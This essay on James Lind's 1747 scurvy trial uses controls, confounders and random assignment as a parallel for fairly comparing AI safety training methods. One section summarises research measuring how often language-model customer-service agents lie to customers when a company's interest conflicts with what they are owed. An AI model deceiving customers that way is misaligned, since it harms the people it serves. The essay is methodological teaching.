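# Lind's scurvy trial and the fair comparison of AI safety training methods

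## What did James Lind do in 1747, and what is the same question for trained AI models?

James Lind (1716–1794) was a Scottish surgeon in the Royal Navy. In May 1747, on board HMS *Salisbury*, he divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs, gave each pair a different remedy, and kept their other conditions as similar as he could. Historians of medicine count this among the first controlled trials, experiments that give comparable groups different treatments over the same period so that readers can attribute differences between the groups to the treatments.

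Researchers who train AI models face a similar problem. They can train several versions of one model, each with a different safety method, and ask which method worked. The parallel is only about method. AI researchers did not get their experiments from Lind, and scurvy does not help explain why a language model lies. But his trial is small enough to understand in full, and most of the ideas that a fair comparison needs are either present in it or clearly missing.

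### Twelve men in the fore-hold

Scurvy comes from going months without vitamin C. Sufferers' gums rot, spots come out on their skin, and they grow too weak to work. It killed at least 380 of the 510 crew on one of the ships that Lord Anson took round the world in the early 1740s, according to Tröhler (2003), in *James Lind and scurvy*. Nobody in Lind's day knew about vitamins, which entered medicine with a 1912 paper, so people had no good way to choose between the many cures on offer. The Royal College of Physicians of London recommended sulphuric acid and some sailors recommended citrus fruit, according to Testing Treatments' *Comparing like with like*, an online guide to medical evidence. Lind chose six remedies that were then in use, though Tröhler notes that he gave no reason for his choice.

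The *Salisbury* was a 50-gun warship patrolling against French shipping. In *Putrid gums and ‘Dead Men’s Cloaths’*, Sutton (2003) uses the captain's log and the muster roll to place the ship in the Bay of Biscay, eight weeks out of port, on 20 May, the day the trial began. About a tenth of the crew had scurvy by then, so Lind had 30 or 40 men to choose from.

Lind chose twelve patients with scurvy whose cases were "as similar as I could have them", as he wrote in "Of the prevention of the scurvy", a chapter of his *Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753). All of them had putrid gums, spots, lassitude and weak knees. They lay together in a compartment for the sick in the fore-hold and ate the same food. In the morning they had gruel sweetened with sugar. Dinner was often fresh mutton broth, and at other times puddings or boiled biscuit with sugar. Supper was barley and raisins, rice and currants, sago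 and wine, or something similar. This diet contained almost no vitamin C, though Lind could not have known that.

He then treated the men in pairs. The doses and results are his own.

| Treatment | Dose for each man | What Lind reported |
|---|---|---|
| Oranges and lemons | Two oranges and one lemon a day, for six days | One man fit for duty after six days; the other well enough to nurse the rest |
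| Cider | A quart a day | Next best: gums, weakness and lassitude somewhat better after a fortnight, and more appetite |
| Elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid) | 25 drops three times a day on an empty stomach, and an acid gargle | Cleaner mouths, no other benefit |
| Vinegar | Two spoonfuls three times a day on an empty stomach, with more in the food and the gargle | No remarkable change; one man had mild diarrhoea after ten days |
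| Sea water | About half a pint a day, as a laxative | No remarkable change |
| Medicinal paste | A lump the size of a nutmeg three times a day, made of garlic, mustard seed, radish root, balsam of Peru and myrrh, with soured barley water to drink | No remarkable change |

(Some modern retellings give a much larger dose of vitriol. Milne (2012), in *Who was James Lind, and what exactly did he achieve?*, has 25 millilitres, but Lind's word was "gutts", the apothecary's term for drops.)

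The courses lasted fourteen days, except for the fruit, which ran out after six. The man who was fit for duty by then still had traces of the spots, and his gums were not yet sound. He took no further medicine except a gargle of elixir of vitriol and was healthy before the ship reached Plymouth in the middle of June. His partner was "the best recovered of any in his condition". Lind ranked the cider second even though the barrel was turning sour. He also noted briefly that he had given the sea water to two of the worst patients, who had stiff tendons behind the knee, a symptom none of the others had. This is a fairly serious problem for any verdict on sea water.

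Lind concluded that citrus fruit worked better against scurvy than any other remedy he had tried at sea, but he did little to publicize this. Milne notes that the account of the trial fills four pages of a 450-page book and has no subheading. The Navy did not issue lemon juice generally until 1795.

### Arms, controls and confounders

Sutton calls the experiment a "six-armed comparative trial". An arm is a group of subjects who all receive the same treatment. The two cider drinkers were one arm and the two men on vinegar were another. A control arm receives no treatment, a standard treatment or an inactive imitation, and the experimenter compares the other arms with it. Some eight centuries before Lind, the Persian physician al-Razi used a control group when he let blood from one group of patients with signs of meningitis and deliberately did not bleed another.

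Lind had no control arm among his twelve men, as Sutton points out. Instead, he compared the men on vinegar, sea water and paste with other scurvy patients who had taken only an occasional mild laxative or something in the evening to ease the chest. The comparison was rough, because he does not say how ill those patients were or where they slept. With the six arms alone, he could have ranked the remedies but not known whether the bottom three helped slightly, did harm or did nothing. The comparison with almost untreated patients suggested that they did nothing.

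An experimenter wants to know the treatment effect, which is the average result with the treatment minus the average result without it, all else equal. Lind did not report averages, but his account allows a crude estimate. If a man counts as 1 when he was fit for duty after six days and 0 when he was not, the citrus arm averages one half. Lind mentions no such recovery among the other ten men, so they average zero, and the difference is one half. This estimate relies on only two men who received citrus, and it compares citrus with five other remedies. It equals the effect of citrus compared with no treatment only if the other remedies had no effect on fitness within six days.

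The words "all else equal" in that definition rule out confounders. A confounder is something other than the treatment that differs between the arms and also affects the result. Testing Treatments gives an example built from Lind's own remedies. Suppose he had given sulphuric acid to men in the first stages of scurvy and citrus to men who were close to death. The men given acid would have done better, although acid was the worse treatment. The confounder would have been how ill the men were at the start. The solution is to compare like with like, so that the treatment is the only systematic difference between the groups.

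Lind held four things roughly constant. He chose men with the same symptoms so that they would be at the same stage of the illness, apart from the lapse over sea water already mentioned. He put them all in the fore-hold, which removed differences in damp, air and exertion, all of which physicians of the time blamed for scurvy. He gave them a common diet, which mattered more than he knew, because a man with private access to fresh greens would have recovered whatever medicine he took. He started all six treatments together, so the twelve men lived through the same days at sea.

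Another chapter of Lind's book, *Of the causes of the scurvy*, shows why that last point matters. In it he compares whole cruises of the *Salisbury*. Scurvy was bad on two spring cruises, one of which ended at Plymouth after ten weeks with 80 of the ship's 350 men more or less sick with it. Yet there was only one case on her longest cruise, from August to October 1746. The men, ship and provisions seemed to him alike each time, but the spring weather had been cold and wet, so he concluded that moist air was the main predisposing cause of the disease.

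He was wrong, and a remark of Sutton's suggests how he could have erred despite reasoning carefully. Vegetables ashore, Sutton observes, would have been low in vitamin C at the end of winter. A crew that sailed in March may well have started with low reserves, while a crew that sailed in August had been able to eat summer produce. If so, the season brought both the wet weather and the low reserves, and Lind noticed only the weather. Comparing those cruises more carefully would not have helped him, because he didn't know that the reserves existed. The trial largely avoids this problem, because all twelve men had left port in the same ship at the same time of year, and every arm had the same weather during the two weeks on the *Salisbury*.

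The weather also shows why one patient's recovery after treatment proves so little. Lind had noticed that men with scurvy usually grew worse after heavy rain and improved when a few dry days followed. A surgeon who gave one sailor vinegar at the start of a dry spell would have seen him improve and might have credited the vinegar. Many illnesses pass without treatment. The James Lind Library's *Why treatment comparisons are essential* illustrates this with an old joke that influenza lasts a week if left to nature and seven days with a doctor's help. A patient's belief in a treatment can also contribute to improvement. In 1863 the American physician Austin Flint described giving thirteen rheumatism patients a very dilute bark extract, which he regarded as inert. They did well and had complete confidence in the extract.

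Lind did not always keep to his own standard. He thought poorly of elixir of vitriol before the trial began because a marine named Walsh had taken it for three weeks as a restorative and still developed scurvy. That one case showed that the elixir could fail to prevent scurvy, but not whether it might halve the number of cases, which a navy would want to know.

Larger numbers also don't help if several things change together. In a footnote Lind prints a letter from Mr Ives, who had looked after the sick on the *Yarmouth*, a ship of 500 men. On one cruise Ives gave every scurvy patient a quart or more of cider a day. The *Yarmouth* had as many cases as other ships in proportion to its size, but only two or three of its men died, compared with 20, 30 or 50 on the others. However, Ives also persuaded many of the same patients to drink sea water, and he kept giving them squills, soap pills, garlic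 and elixir of vitriol. The other ships had different surgeons and stores, and may have come from different voyages. His letter covers far more patients than Lind's trial but gives much weaker evidence about cider. Ives himself claimed only a palliative benefit for it.

The James Lind Library says loose comparisons can still be reliable when a treatment works dramatically, as insulin does in diabetes. Citrus works dramatically against scurvy, which is why testing it on two men was enough to point Lind in the right direction. Most treatments have weaker effects, so a small bias in how the groups are made up can be as large as the effect itself. Later experimenters assigned treatments by chance instead of relying on the surgeon's judgment.

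### The same question for a trained model

Suppose a laboratory has one language model and several candidate safety methods. One method trains the model on examples of honest answers. Another rewards the model whenever it admits something awkward. The laboratory wants to know which methods reduce deception, and by how much.

AI laboratories do ask this question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. They also gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours to devise rival methods for the same tests. Each method is in effect a remedy that somebody recommends, and the laboratory needs a way to choose among them.

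A fair comparison also needs something to count, as Lind counted spots and sore gums. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes one way of counting lies. The model plays a customer-service agent dealing with a customer who is owed, say, a refund that the company would prefer not to pay. Before the conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question to check that it knows what the customer is owed. If it answers wrongly, they drop the case, because a false statement might then be an honest mistake. If it answers correctly, they privately tell it what the company would like, without ever telling it to lie, and let it talk to the customer. A second model judges the conversation and must quote any false claim exactly. The deception rate is the share of these conversations that contain a lie, calculated separately for eight areas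 of business and then averaged with equal weight. The researchers then trained models either towards honesty or towards the company's interest, and compared the rates.

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which together determine how it continues a piece of text. Training means adjusting those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides the process into stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. For leading models this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of language and many facts but has not been specifically trained in how to treat a user.

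That schooling comes from post-training, the later training that shapes how a base model answers, refuses and behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples, such as well-written replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the developer's system rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones. Developers mostly apply safety methods during post-training, partly because it needs far less computing than pretraining, so a laboratory can run it more than once.

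A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and it yields one model. During a run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at that point. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six open models in which each stage of training starts from the checkpoint produced by the previous stage. The release contains 380 checkpoints and 58 training runs. For the largest model, the team started five separate reinforcement-learning runs from a single checkpoint, each for a different skill, such as web search or using software tools. They did this to merge the results afterwards, not to compare them. But an experimenter could use the same method to compare five kinds of training on identical starting models, whereas Lind's patients were only similar to one another.

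Training also involves chance. The parameters start at random values, and the training examples arrive in a shuffled order. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices, so using the same seed again gives the same starting values and the same shuffle. A model trained in more than one stage has more than one seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) distinguish a pretraining seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, from a post-training seed, which in their experiment sets only the order of the examples. They used 25 collections of pretraining text, three pretraining seeds for each collection and two post-training seeds for each base model, which makes 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. Two models that differ only in a seed are different models, even though a physician would say they had received the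 same treatment.

The last term is model variant, a model whose training differs from another's in one deliberate respect. Many published models that look like variants don't meet this definition. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three lines of post-training that developers ran from the same base model, OLMo 3 7B. One aims at explicit reasoning, one aims at conversation, and the third applies reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning first. If one of the resulting models lied less than the others, nobody could say which of the several differences in training was responsible, as with the cider and the squills on the *Yarmouth*.

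In an invented example, a laboratory makes two copies of a customer-service model checkpoint. It trains the first on 10,000 dialogues in which the assistant tells customers what they are owed even when this costs the company money. It trains the second on 10,000 ordinary service dialogues of the same length, in which honesty never costs the company money. The number of training steps, the settings and the seed are the same for both. The laboratory then tests both copies on the same 400 conversations in which there is something to gain by lying. The honesty-trained copy lies in 60 of them (15%) and the other in 100 (25%), so the estimated treatment effect is 15 − 25 = −10 percentage points.

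The second copy is the control arm, which separates the effect of the honesty dialogues from the effect of extra training in general. Suppose the untouched checkpoint lies in 120 of the 400 conversations, or 30%. Compared with that checkpoint, the honesty dialogues appear to have reduced lying by 15 percentage points. But 10,000 dialogues about nothing in particular reduced it by 5 points, perhaps because any further practice at customer service makes the model's answers more careful. The honesty in the dialogues accounts for only the other 10 points, so a laboratory that skipped the second copy would overstate its method's effect by half.

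If the honesty-trained variant had started from a later checkpoint that already lied less, it would have had the same advantage as the mild cases who got the sulphuric acid. If it had trained for twice as many steps, the extra training could account for part of the gap. A laboratory can rule out both with a few lines in a configuration file, which is much easier than finding twelve sailors with the same symptoms. Chance is harder to rule out, because each arm in the example is a single training run, and even Lind had two men in each of his. If the laboratory repeated the honesty training with a new seed, the new model might lie in 12% of the conversations or in 22%, and the laboratory cannot predict which from the 400 conversations it has already run.

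## How fair was Lind's comparison?

Lind picked similar men, put them in one compartment and gave them the same diet. He was less careful about nearly everything else, but he reported most of his lapses, so a reader can work out which remedies those lapses favoured.

### Which way the lapses lean

Lind did not explain how he decided which man got which remedy, as Milne points out, and he was not neutral. He expected little of elixir of vitriol and may well have expected a lot of the fruit. Physicians had been recommending oranges and lemons against scurvy for more than a century, according to Hughes (1975), in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*. A surgeon who hopes a remedy will work can, without noticing, give it to the men who look most likely to recover. He can also save a scarce remedy for the sickest, but Lind did not do that with the fruit, since he gave the two worst cases sea water.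 So if his choice of patients affected the citrus result at all, it probably made the fruit look more effective.

Wyatt (1976), in *James Lind and the Prevention of Scurvy*, mostly defends Lind but thinks this use of the worst patients was a serious weakness. He thinks Lind should have allocated the remedies at random, or at least tried one of the promising ones on one of the two worst men. The sea-water pair were sicker at the start than the men given the other five remedies, which gave those remedies an advantage and could have hidden a modest benefit from sea water.

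In *Of the causes of the scurvy*, Lind also used the same two men to argue against the common belief that the sea salt in sailors' food caused scurvy. The men drank half a pint or more of salt water a day for a fortnight and seemed to him no worse at the end. Very sick men suit this question fairly well, because anything harmful ought to show in them quickly (unless they were already so ill that Lind could not have noticed a further decline). But they are a poor choice for testing whether sea water cures scurvy. Lind was careful to write that he had cleared only sea water of blame, not salted meat and fish.

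The shortage of fruit put citrus at a disadvantage, since it had only six days to work while the other remedies had fourteen. Lind stopped giving the fruit because he had used up what the ship could spare, not because the men looked well, so he did not choose a flattering moment. Afterwards, one of the two men was fit to go back to work and the other got up to nurse the rest. By the time Lind judged the other treatments at the end of the fortnight, the citrus pair were no longer living as the other ten did. The first six days are therefore the most reliable part of the citrus result, as well as the most striking.

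The citrus patient who was fit for duty went on to use a gargle of elixir of vitriol. Lind had seen this gargle clean the mouths of the vitriol pair, so it may have helped heal the man's gums, in which case the report overstates the fruit's effect on them. But the gargle does not explain why he could work after six days, because the vitriol pair used it for two weeks and Lind saw no other improvement in them.

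Several of the remedies combined more than one treatment. The two men given vinegar also had it in their gruel and other food, so their diet differed slightly from the other patients'. The men on the medicinal paste also drank barley water soured with tamarinds, and Lind purged them three or four times with cream of tartar. If they had recovered, he could not have known which part of the treatment was responsible. Nor could he separate the effects of oranges and lemons, since both men given fruit ate both. He wrote in *Of the prevention of the scurvy* that he was inclined to think oranges the better of the two, but his trial gave no evidence for this.

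Finally, Lind judged the results himself, knowing what each man had taken. Today's experimenters try to prevent this by blinding, which means keeping patients, staff or judges from knowing which arm a result comes from. A surgeon's hopes affect some findings more than others. Lind is unlikely to have imagined that a sailor with weak knees was back at work, although he presumably decided himself that the man was fit. He could more easily have imagined the improvement he reported in the two cider drinkers, whose gum symptoms and weakness had "somewhat abated". The patients also knew what they were getting. The citrus men ate their fruit "with greediness", and patients who like their treatment may report feeling stronger.

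None of these lapses comes close to explaining how one man became fit for duty in six days. But they make it doubtful that cider was the second-best treatment, and the trial provides very little evidence about whether sea water might help slightly.

### The patients who took almost nothing

Writers on Lind often state that his trial had no untreated comparison. Sutton writes that there was "no control or placebo group", and Wyatt agrees. A recent example is *‘A Defence of Physick’* (Cooper and Cooper, 2025), a study of the London physician Thomas Reeve. In 1744 Reeve proposed a fair test of tar water, a fashionable cure-all. The experimenter would take people as alike as possible in age, sex, constitution and way of living, all at one time and place, and give tar water to only half of them. Cooper and Cooper remark that Lind's trial had no such untreated group, presumably because Lind already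 knew how scurvy progresses without treatment.

Lind did compare three of his treatment groups with other scurvy patients, whom he had barely treated, so this is misleading about the trial as a whole, though true of the twelve men.

The correction matters because Wyatt bases an objection on the supposed gap. He suggests that the oranges and lemons may have done nothing and the other remedies may have made the scurvy worse. Lind's extra comparison answers most of this objection. If vinegar, sea water and paste had done serious harm, the men who took them should have ended up worse than the patients who took almost nothing, but Lind saw no remarkable difference. The cider drinkers improved, which leaves only the elixir as possibly harmful. Even if it was, the two men given citrus still did far better than the patients who took almost nothing.

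Wyatt also argues that the Hippocratic Oath would have stopped Lind from leaving two sailors untreated. Lind's own account suggests that he was less troubled by this than Wyatt supposes, since he evidently gave some of the scurvy patients outside the trial very little treatment.

It was still a weak control. Lind did not count these patients, and his two descriptions of them disagree. *Of the prevention of the scurvy* says they had taken mild medicines. *Of the causes of the scurvy*, which compares the sea-water pair with untreated patients, says they "had taken no medicine whatever". Lind probably wrote loosely about people he had not been watching closely, though he may have had two sets of patients in mind.

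### Mr Ives's cider

Mr Ives's letter about cider on the *Yarmouth* illustrates a problem that Lind's trial avoided. Ives gave cider to every scurvy patient on the ship, so he had nobody on board to compare them with. He could only compare the two or three deaths on the *Yarmouth* with the dozens on other ships, or with his own previous cruise, when the *Yarmouth* had lost as large a share of her men as the other ships had.

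Ives's count of deaths is also incomplete. When the ship reached port, he sent "a great many in very dreadful circumstances" ashore to the hospital, but he did not report what became of them. Sutton found the same gap in the log of the *Salisbury*, which omits men who died in hospital. We therefore cannot tell from Ives's figures whether cider saved his patients or only delayed their deaths until they were ashore.

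Ives noted that his few deaths came at the end of the cruise, a week or ten days after the cider had run out. This could mean that the cider had been working, but scurvy also gets worse the longer a crew stays at sea, so deaths should cluster at the end of a cruise even if cider does nothing. To tell these explanations apart, Ives would have needed some patients whose cider did not run out, or some who never had any.

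Wyatt nevertheless reads the letter as showing that cider cut the deaths, and he tries to show that this was possible. Hughes had measured 0.33 mg of vitamin C per 100 ml in a modern commercial cider. At that strength, a quart a day supplies about 3.8 mg and three pints about 5.8 mg, and 5 to 10 mg a day may be enough to prevent scurvy. Wyatt adds that old-fashioned cider was stronger and may have improved the men's appetites, so that they ate more of their other food. Hughes replied that the other food, such as gruel and boiled biscuit, contained no vitamin C, so eating more of it would not have helped. Lind's cider pair cannot settle this dispute, but unlike Ives's patients, they can be compared with ten men who were on the same ship over the same days and drank no cider.

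### Did the trial happen?

Sutton went through the ship's papers, in which one page of the weekly roll-call survives. The page covers 1747 and includes a count of the sick. Throughout Lind's voyage, that count is usually zero and never more than two. Sutton observes that, on the Navy's own figures, Lind had no sickness on the *Salisbury* to treat.

Milne mentions that some people have therefore alleged that Lind made the trial up, and cites a 2009 review by J. H. Baron. It is hard to identify anyone who made this allegation. In a 2013 reply to Milne, Baron wrote that the credit should go to Sutton, since he himself had not known that the ship's papers survived. But Sutton did not accuse Lind of inventing the trial. He supposed that the Navy defined sickness harshly and tolerated scurvy in a tenth of a crew, much as people now tolerate obesity. He also suspected a culture of denying illness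 at sea. Tobias Smollett, a former surgeon's mate, depicted such denial in his 1748 novel *Roderick Random*, in which a captain who hears that he has 61 sick men swears that he will have none in his ship.

Sutton's explanation works well for men with sore gums who were still on their feet. It is less convincing for twelve men who lay for up to a fortnight in the compartment for the sick, where an officer counting the sick would surely have looked. The roll-call does record illness in harbour, where about a quarter of the crew fell ill from 22 June, probably with something like dysentery. That record is equally consistent with the Navy hiding sickness at sea and with the ship having none until she reached port.

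Other evidence supports Lind's account. The captain's log records barrels of rice and raisins coming aboard in March, which surprised Sutton but is consistent with Lind's report that his patients had rice, currants and raisins for supper. Patrols of this kind did produce scurvy. Lind quotes a Dr Huxham, who described terrible scurvy among the sailors whom Admiral Martin's fleet brought back to Plymouth in July 1746. The captain of the *Salisbury*, George Edgcumbe, was alive when Lind published and could have contradicted him. Lind also dedicated a later book to Edgcumbe, which would have been strange if Edgcumbe knew the trial was made up.

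All this makes it unlikely that Lind invented the trial, but it does not show that twelve men took six remedies. The only evidence for that is Lind's word. Milne reports that the late Sir James Watt told him Lind had described the trial to an association of naval surgeons, but Milne could not give a reference for this. Milne's main reply is that even a fabricated account would illustrate a way of thinking about how to compare treatments. That is a fair defence of Lind's place in the history of method, but a fabricated account would not be evidence that lemons cure scurvy.

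### A comparison can only rank what is in it

Hughes makes a different criticism, which would hold even if Lind had allocated, treated and judged his patients perfectly. He argues that the trial succeeded because one of the six remedies contained vitamin C and the other five did not, and that Lind gave no sign of having chosen the remedies for any reason except that ships' surgeons favoured them.

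Hughes supports this with two imaginary trials. In the first, Lind replaces the oranges and lemons with mineral water or tar water. Nobody recovers, and Lind learns only that six remedies fail. In the second, Lind takes his remedies from *Primitive Physic*, a popular manual by John Wesley. Hughes picks six of its eleven scurvy remedies: nettle juice, goosegrass juice, pulped orange, orange juice in milk, lemon juice with sugar, and a mixture of cresses, mustard and scurvy grass. All six contain plenty of vitamin C, so all twelve men would almost certainly have recovered. Hughes thinks the trial would then have done little more than confirm what Wesley and others had already observed.

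The second case is less hopeless than he suggests, because Lind also had patients who were barely treated. If the patients in all six arms had recovered while those patients stayed ill, Lind would have learned that all six remedies work. Without them, he could not have told whether the remedies worked or the patients had recovered for another reason, such as good weather.

Wyatt disagrees that Lind's choice of treatments was haphazard. He thinks Lind may have set two promising remedies, fruit and cider, against four he had already seen fail, so that he could compare the four men given the promising remedies with the other eight. Lind's low opinion of the elixir fits this, and the argument over salt gave him a reason to include sea water. But Lind did not say this was his plan. Even if Wyatt is right, a comparison can only show which of the included treatments is best, and Lind could not have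 learned from his results what he had left out.

### Why the result did not settle practice

The Navy did not issue lemon juice generally until 1795, 42 years after Lind published. Milne finds little evidence that Lind ever clearly urged lemon juice on the Admiralty. He traces the popular story of a heroic doctor defeated by stupid officials to the *Dictionary of National Biography* of 1893, which used Lind's life to attack official inertia.

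Part of the trouble was that Lind thought scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion, not the lack of something in the diet. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (Bartholomew, 2002) argues that knowing about vitamin C makes it harder for modern readers to see what Lind believed. The trial seems much less decisive when read as part of his whole book. In *A Treatise of the Scurvy*, Lind supposed that moisture was the main underlying cause, that cold could weaken the digestion, and that blocked perspiration left the body with too much fluid. On this view, fruit was one of several useful remedies. His chapter on the cure recommends pure dry air together with green vegetables "almost of any sort", and he put the change of air first.

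Lind chose a remedy by careful comparison, but he rejected the best available theory of scurvy on the strength of anecdotes. A writer named Bachstrom had argued that the sole cause of scurvy was going without fresh vegetables and fruit for a long time. Lind replied with counterexamples in *Of the causes of the scurvy*. Ancient towns had held out under siege for months or years, and their historians did not describe scurvy. People in parts of the Highlands had no greens for five or six months of the year and rarely got the disease. He had known sailors who ate vegetables only two or three times a month on a three-year voyage and stayed well. Lind did not know what else these people ate, or how much of the then-unknown substance that prevents scurvy they had in their bodies to begin with.

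His advice was also mixed. Milne calls the book "long, difficult and contradictory" and says it never clearly states that citrus juice cures scurvy. In the third edition, of 1772, Lind wrote that he had relieved many hundreds of patients with lemon juice, but he now judged confinement to be a main reason the disease persisted on long voyages. He also recommended an infusion of malt, which someone at the Admiralty could have cited to justify buying malt because it was cheap.

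The most damaging problem was that the trial tested fresh oranges and lemons, but Lind recommended a concentrate called rob, because fresh fruit is bulky and goes mouldy at sea. The maker strained the juice, stood it in a glazed basin in nearly boiling water for several hours until it was as thick as syrup, and corked it in bottles. Lind promised that this would preserve the virtues of the fruit "entire for years", but his trial gave no evidence for this claim.

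Hughes followed the recipe with 25 oranges and measured the vitamin C at each stage.

| Stage | Vitamin C per 100 ml | Total as Hughes printed it | Lost since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh juice (800 ml) | 48 mg | 3.84 g | – |
| Freshly made rob (80 ml) | 240 mg | 1.92 g | 50% |
| After 7 days | 220 mg | 1.76 g | 54% |
| After 14 days | 180 mg | 1.44 g | 63% |
| After 28 days | 62 mg | 0.50 g | 87% |

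The printed totals are ten times too high. At 48 mg per 100 ml, 800 ml of juice contains 384 mg, or 0.384 g, and every figure in that column has the same error. The percentages are right, and Hughes's argument depends only on them.

Wyatt defends the rob because it takes up less space. Twenty-five oranges fill about 5 litres of a ship's hold, while their rob fills 80 ml. He calculates that four-week-old rob still holds about seven times as much vitamin C as fresh oranges that take up the same space. He adds that sealed barrels kept below the waterline might have preserved the rob better than Hughes's room did. Hughes replies that 28 days is too short to matter, because scurvy appears after 90 to 200 days at sea. His figures support this, because if the loss had continued at the rate of the last fortnight, the rob from all 25 oranges would have contained less than 1 mg of vitamin C by day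 90, when a sailor would have needed at least 5 mg every day.

Other remedies that Lind recommended did no better when Hughes tested them. The vitamin C in bottled gooseberries fell from 65 mg per 100 g to nothing in five weeks, and pickled onions had no measurable amount. Hughes infers that Lind cannot have tested these remedies, despite promising to confirm everything by experience.

The rob disappointed sailors and surgeons who tried it. Captain Cook did not think highly of it, and the naval physician Gilbert Blane considered it inferior to fresh fruit. Someone who had read Lind and tried the rob without success had a sensible reason to doubt citrus altogether. By the usual account, the Admiralty changed its mind after a fleet carrying lemon juice preserved in alcohol left for India in 1793 and reached Madras nineteen weeks later without scurvy. The voyage had no control arm, but the preserved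 juice was still effective when the sailors drank it.

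## What does random assignment add to careful matching?

Lind matched twelve patients as well as he could and then chose which remedy each one got. Random assignment leaves that choice to chance. Physicians had proposed something like it a century before Lind, but it became standard in medicine only in the second half of the twentieth century. Statisticians and philosophers still disagree about how much it adds to careful matching.

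### Lots and alternate cases

The Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont rejected bloodletting and purging, the usual treatments for fever. In *Ortus medicinæ*, which his son published in 1648, he challenged orthodox physicians to a contest. They would take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers, divide them into two equal groups, and cast lots to decide which group he would treat and which his opponents would treat. Each side would stake 300 florins, treat its patients in its own way, and count the funerals.

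It isn't clear what the lots were for. In the James Lind Library's *A challenge to Galenic medical theory and practice*, the translator, Iain Donaldson, thinks van Helmont probably meant to form the two halves first and then draw lots for them, though he may have meant to draw a lot for each patient. A single draw would stop either side from securing the healthier patients for itself. But if one half was much healthier to begin with, the side that drew it would have far fewer funerals whatever the treatments did. Separate draws for 500 patients would rarely produce such unequal halves. Donaldson doubts that the contest ever took place, because van Helmont would certainly have boasted of winning it.

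George Starkey, an American-born follower of van Helmont in London, issued a similar challenge in 1658. Cooper and Cooper write that he too proposed drawing lots, but the passage printed in the James Lind Library's *George Starkey's 1658 challenge to Galenists to compare their treatment results* doesn't mention lots. Starkey wanted to take the patients ten at a time. One side would divide the ten into two groups of five, the other side would choose a group to treat, and the divider would treat the remaining five. The two sides would take turns dividing. This method gives the divider a reason to make the groups equal, but only in respects that he can see.

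Thomas Reeve's "fair experiment" of 1744 didn't assign people by lot either. He asked for twenty careful comparisons between similar people, with those who drank tar water doing better in nearly all of them. Repeating a comparison reduces the risk of being misled by chance, but it doesn't remove the bias of an experimenter who favours the same side every time.

In the nineteenth century some doctors began to use alternation, giving the treatment to every second patient. Thomas Graham Balfour used it to test whether belladonna prevents scarlet fever, in a trial reported in 1854. The James Lind Library's *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation* reports that he took 151 boys alternately from a list "to avoid the imputation of selection". Chance allocation was much rarer. The earliest known report of it in a clinical trial dates from 1835, when sceptical physicians in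 Nuremberg tested whether people could notice any effect from a homeopathic solution. They numbered the vials of solution and of neutral liquid and shuffled them before handing them out.

Many doctors thought alternation was random. In 1898 the Danish physician Johannes Fibiger tested a diphtheria serum by giving it to patients admitted on every second day, and wrote of "randomly selected patients". Robert Matthews, in the James Lind Library's *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials*, calls this belief the Quasirandomness Fallacy. Alternation is a fixed rule, so it gives random groups only if patients arrive in random order, which haphazard arrival doesn't guarantee.

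### Why Hill sealed the envelopes

Alternation also has a practical weakness because everyone knows which treatment the next patient will get. In the early 1930s the UK Medical Research Council ran a trial of a serum for pneumonia in several hospitals and told the doctors to alternate. Some of them deliberately put older patients in the control arm to avoid wasting serum on them. Older patients are more likely to die of pneumonia, so this would have made the serum look better than it was. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill reviewed the trial in December 1933, and his report was so critical that the Council would not show it even to the doctors concerned.

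Hill helped to design the Medical Research Council's next famous trial, which tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. The Council's *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (1948) describes the precautions taken in assigning patients. Hill used random numbers to draw up a separate series of assignments for each sex at each hospital. Each assignment was sealed in an envelope marked only with the hospital's name and a number, and staff opened it only after they had admitted the patient.

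This is allocation concealment, which means keeping the next assignment unknown to whoever enters subjects into the trial. It differs from blinding, because the doctors learned afterwards who was getting the drug. Randomness alone would not have been enough. If a random list hangs on the ward wall and the next place is in the control arm, a doctor can hold a promising patient back until a treatment place comes up. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* points out that he can also describe the trial less attractively to that patient or set a stricter standard for admitting him. Hill added in the 1955 edition of his textbook that a doctor afraid of being biased may overcorrect, which does just as much harm.

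The trial had 107 patients, according to The Clinical Times, a medical website. Hill's envelopes assigned 55 to streptomycin and bed rest and 52 to bed rest alone. After six months, 7% of the streptomycin arm and 27% of the control arm had died, which works out at 4 and 14 deaths. Streptomycin was scarce in Britain, so many patients would have gone without it anyway, which made it easier to justify withholding it from about half the patients in the trial.

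### Where the probabilities come from

Hill's reasons for random allocation were practical. The statistician Ronald Fisher had already given a different reason in the 1920s, while working on crops at the Rothamsted agricultural station. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, explains the argument in Fisher's 1926 essay.

Suppose a farmer manures one acre, leaves a similar acre without manure, and gets a 10% higher yield from the manured one. He needs to know how often two acres treated alike would differ by that much. Fisher estimated that finding out from records alone would take about 500 years of them, or ten years if the farmer trusted the usual theory of errors. If those ten years of records gave a standard error of 3%, for example, chance would produce a difference above about 6.7% in only one year in twenty. Fisher then argued that the farmer needs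 no past records if he uses several plots and chooses at random which ones to manure.

If the manure does nothing, each plot would have yielded the same with or without it. The farmer knows every way the lots could have fallen and that all were equally likely. In a permutation test, he works out the difference each assignment would have shown and counts how many are at least as large as the one he found. If only 1 assignment in 100 gives so large a difference, then either the manure works or the lots happened to produce a 1-in-100 result.

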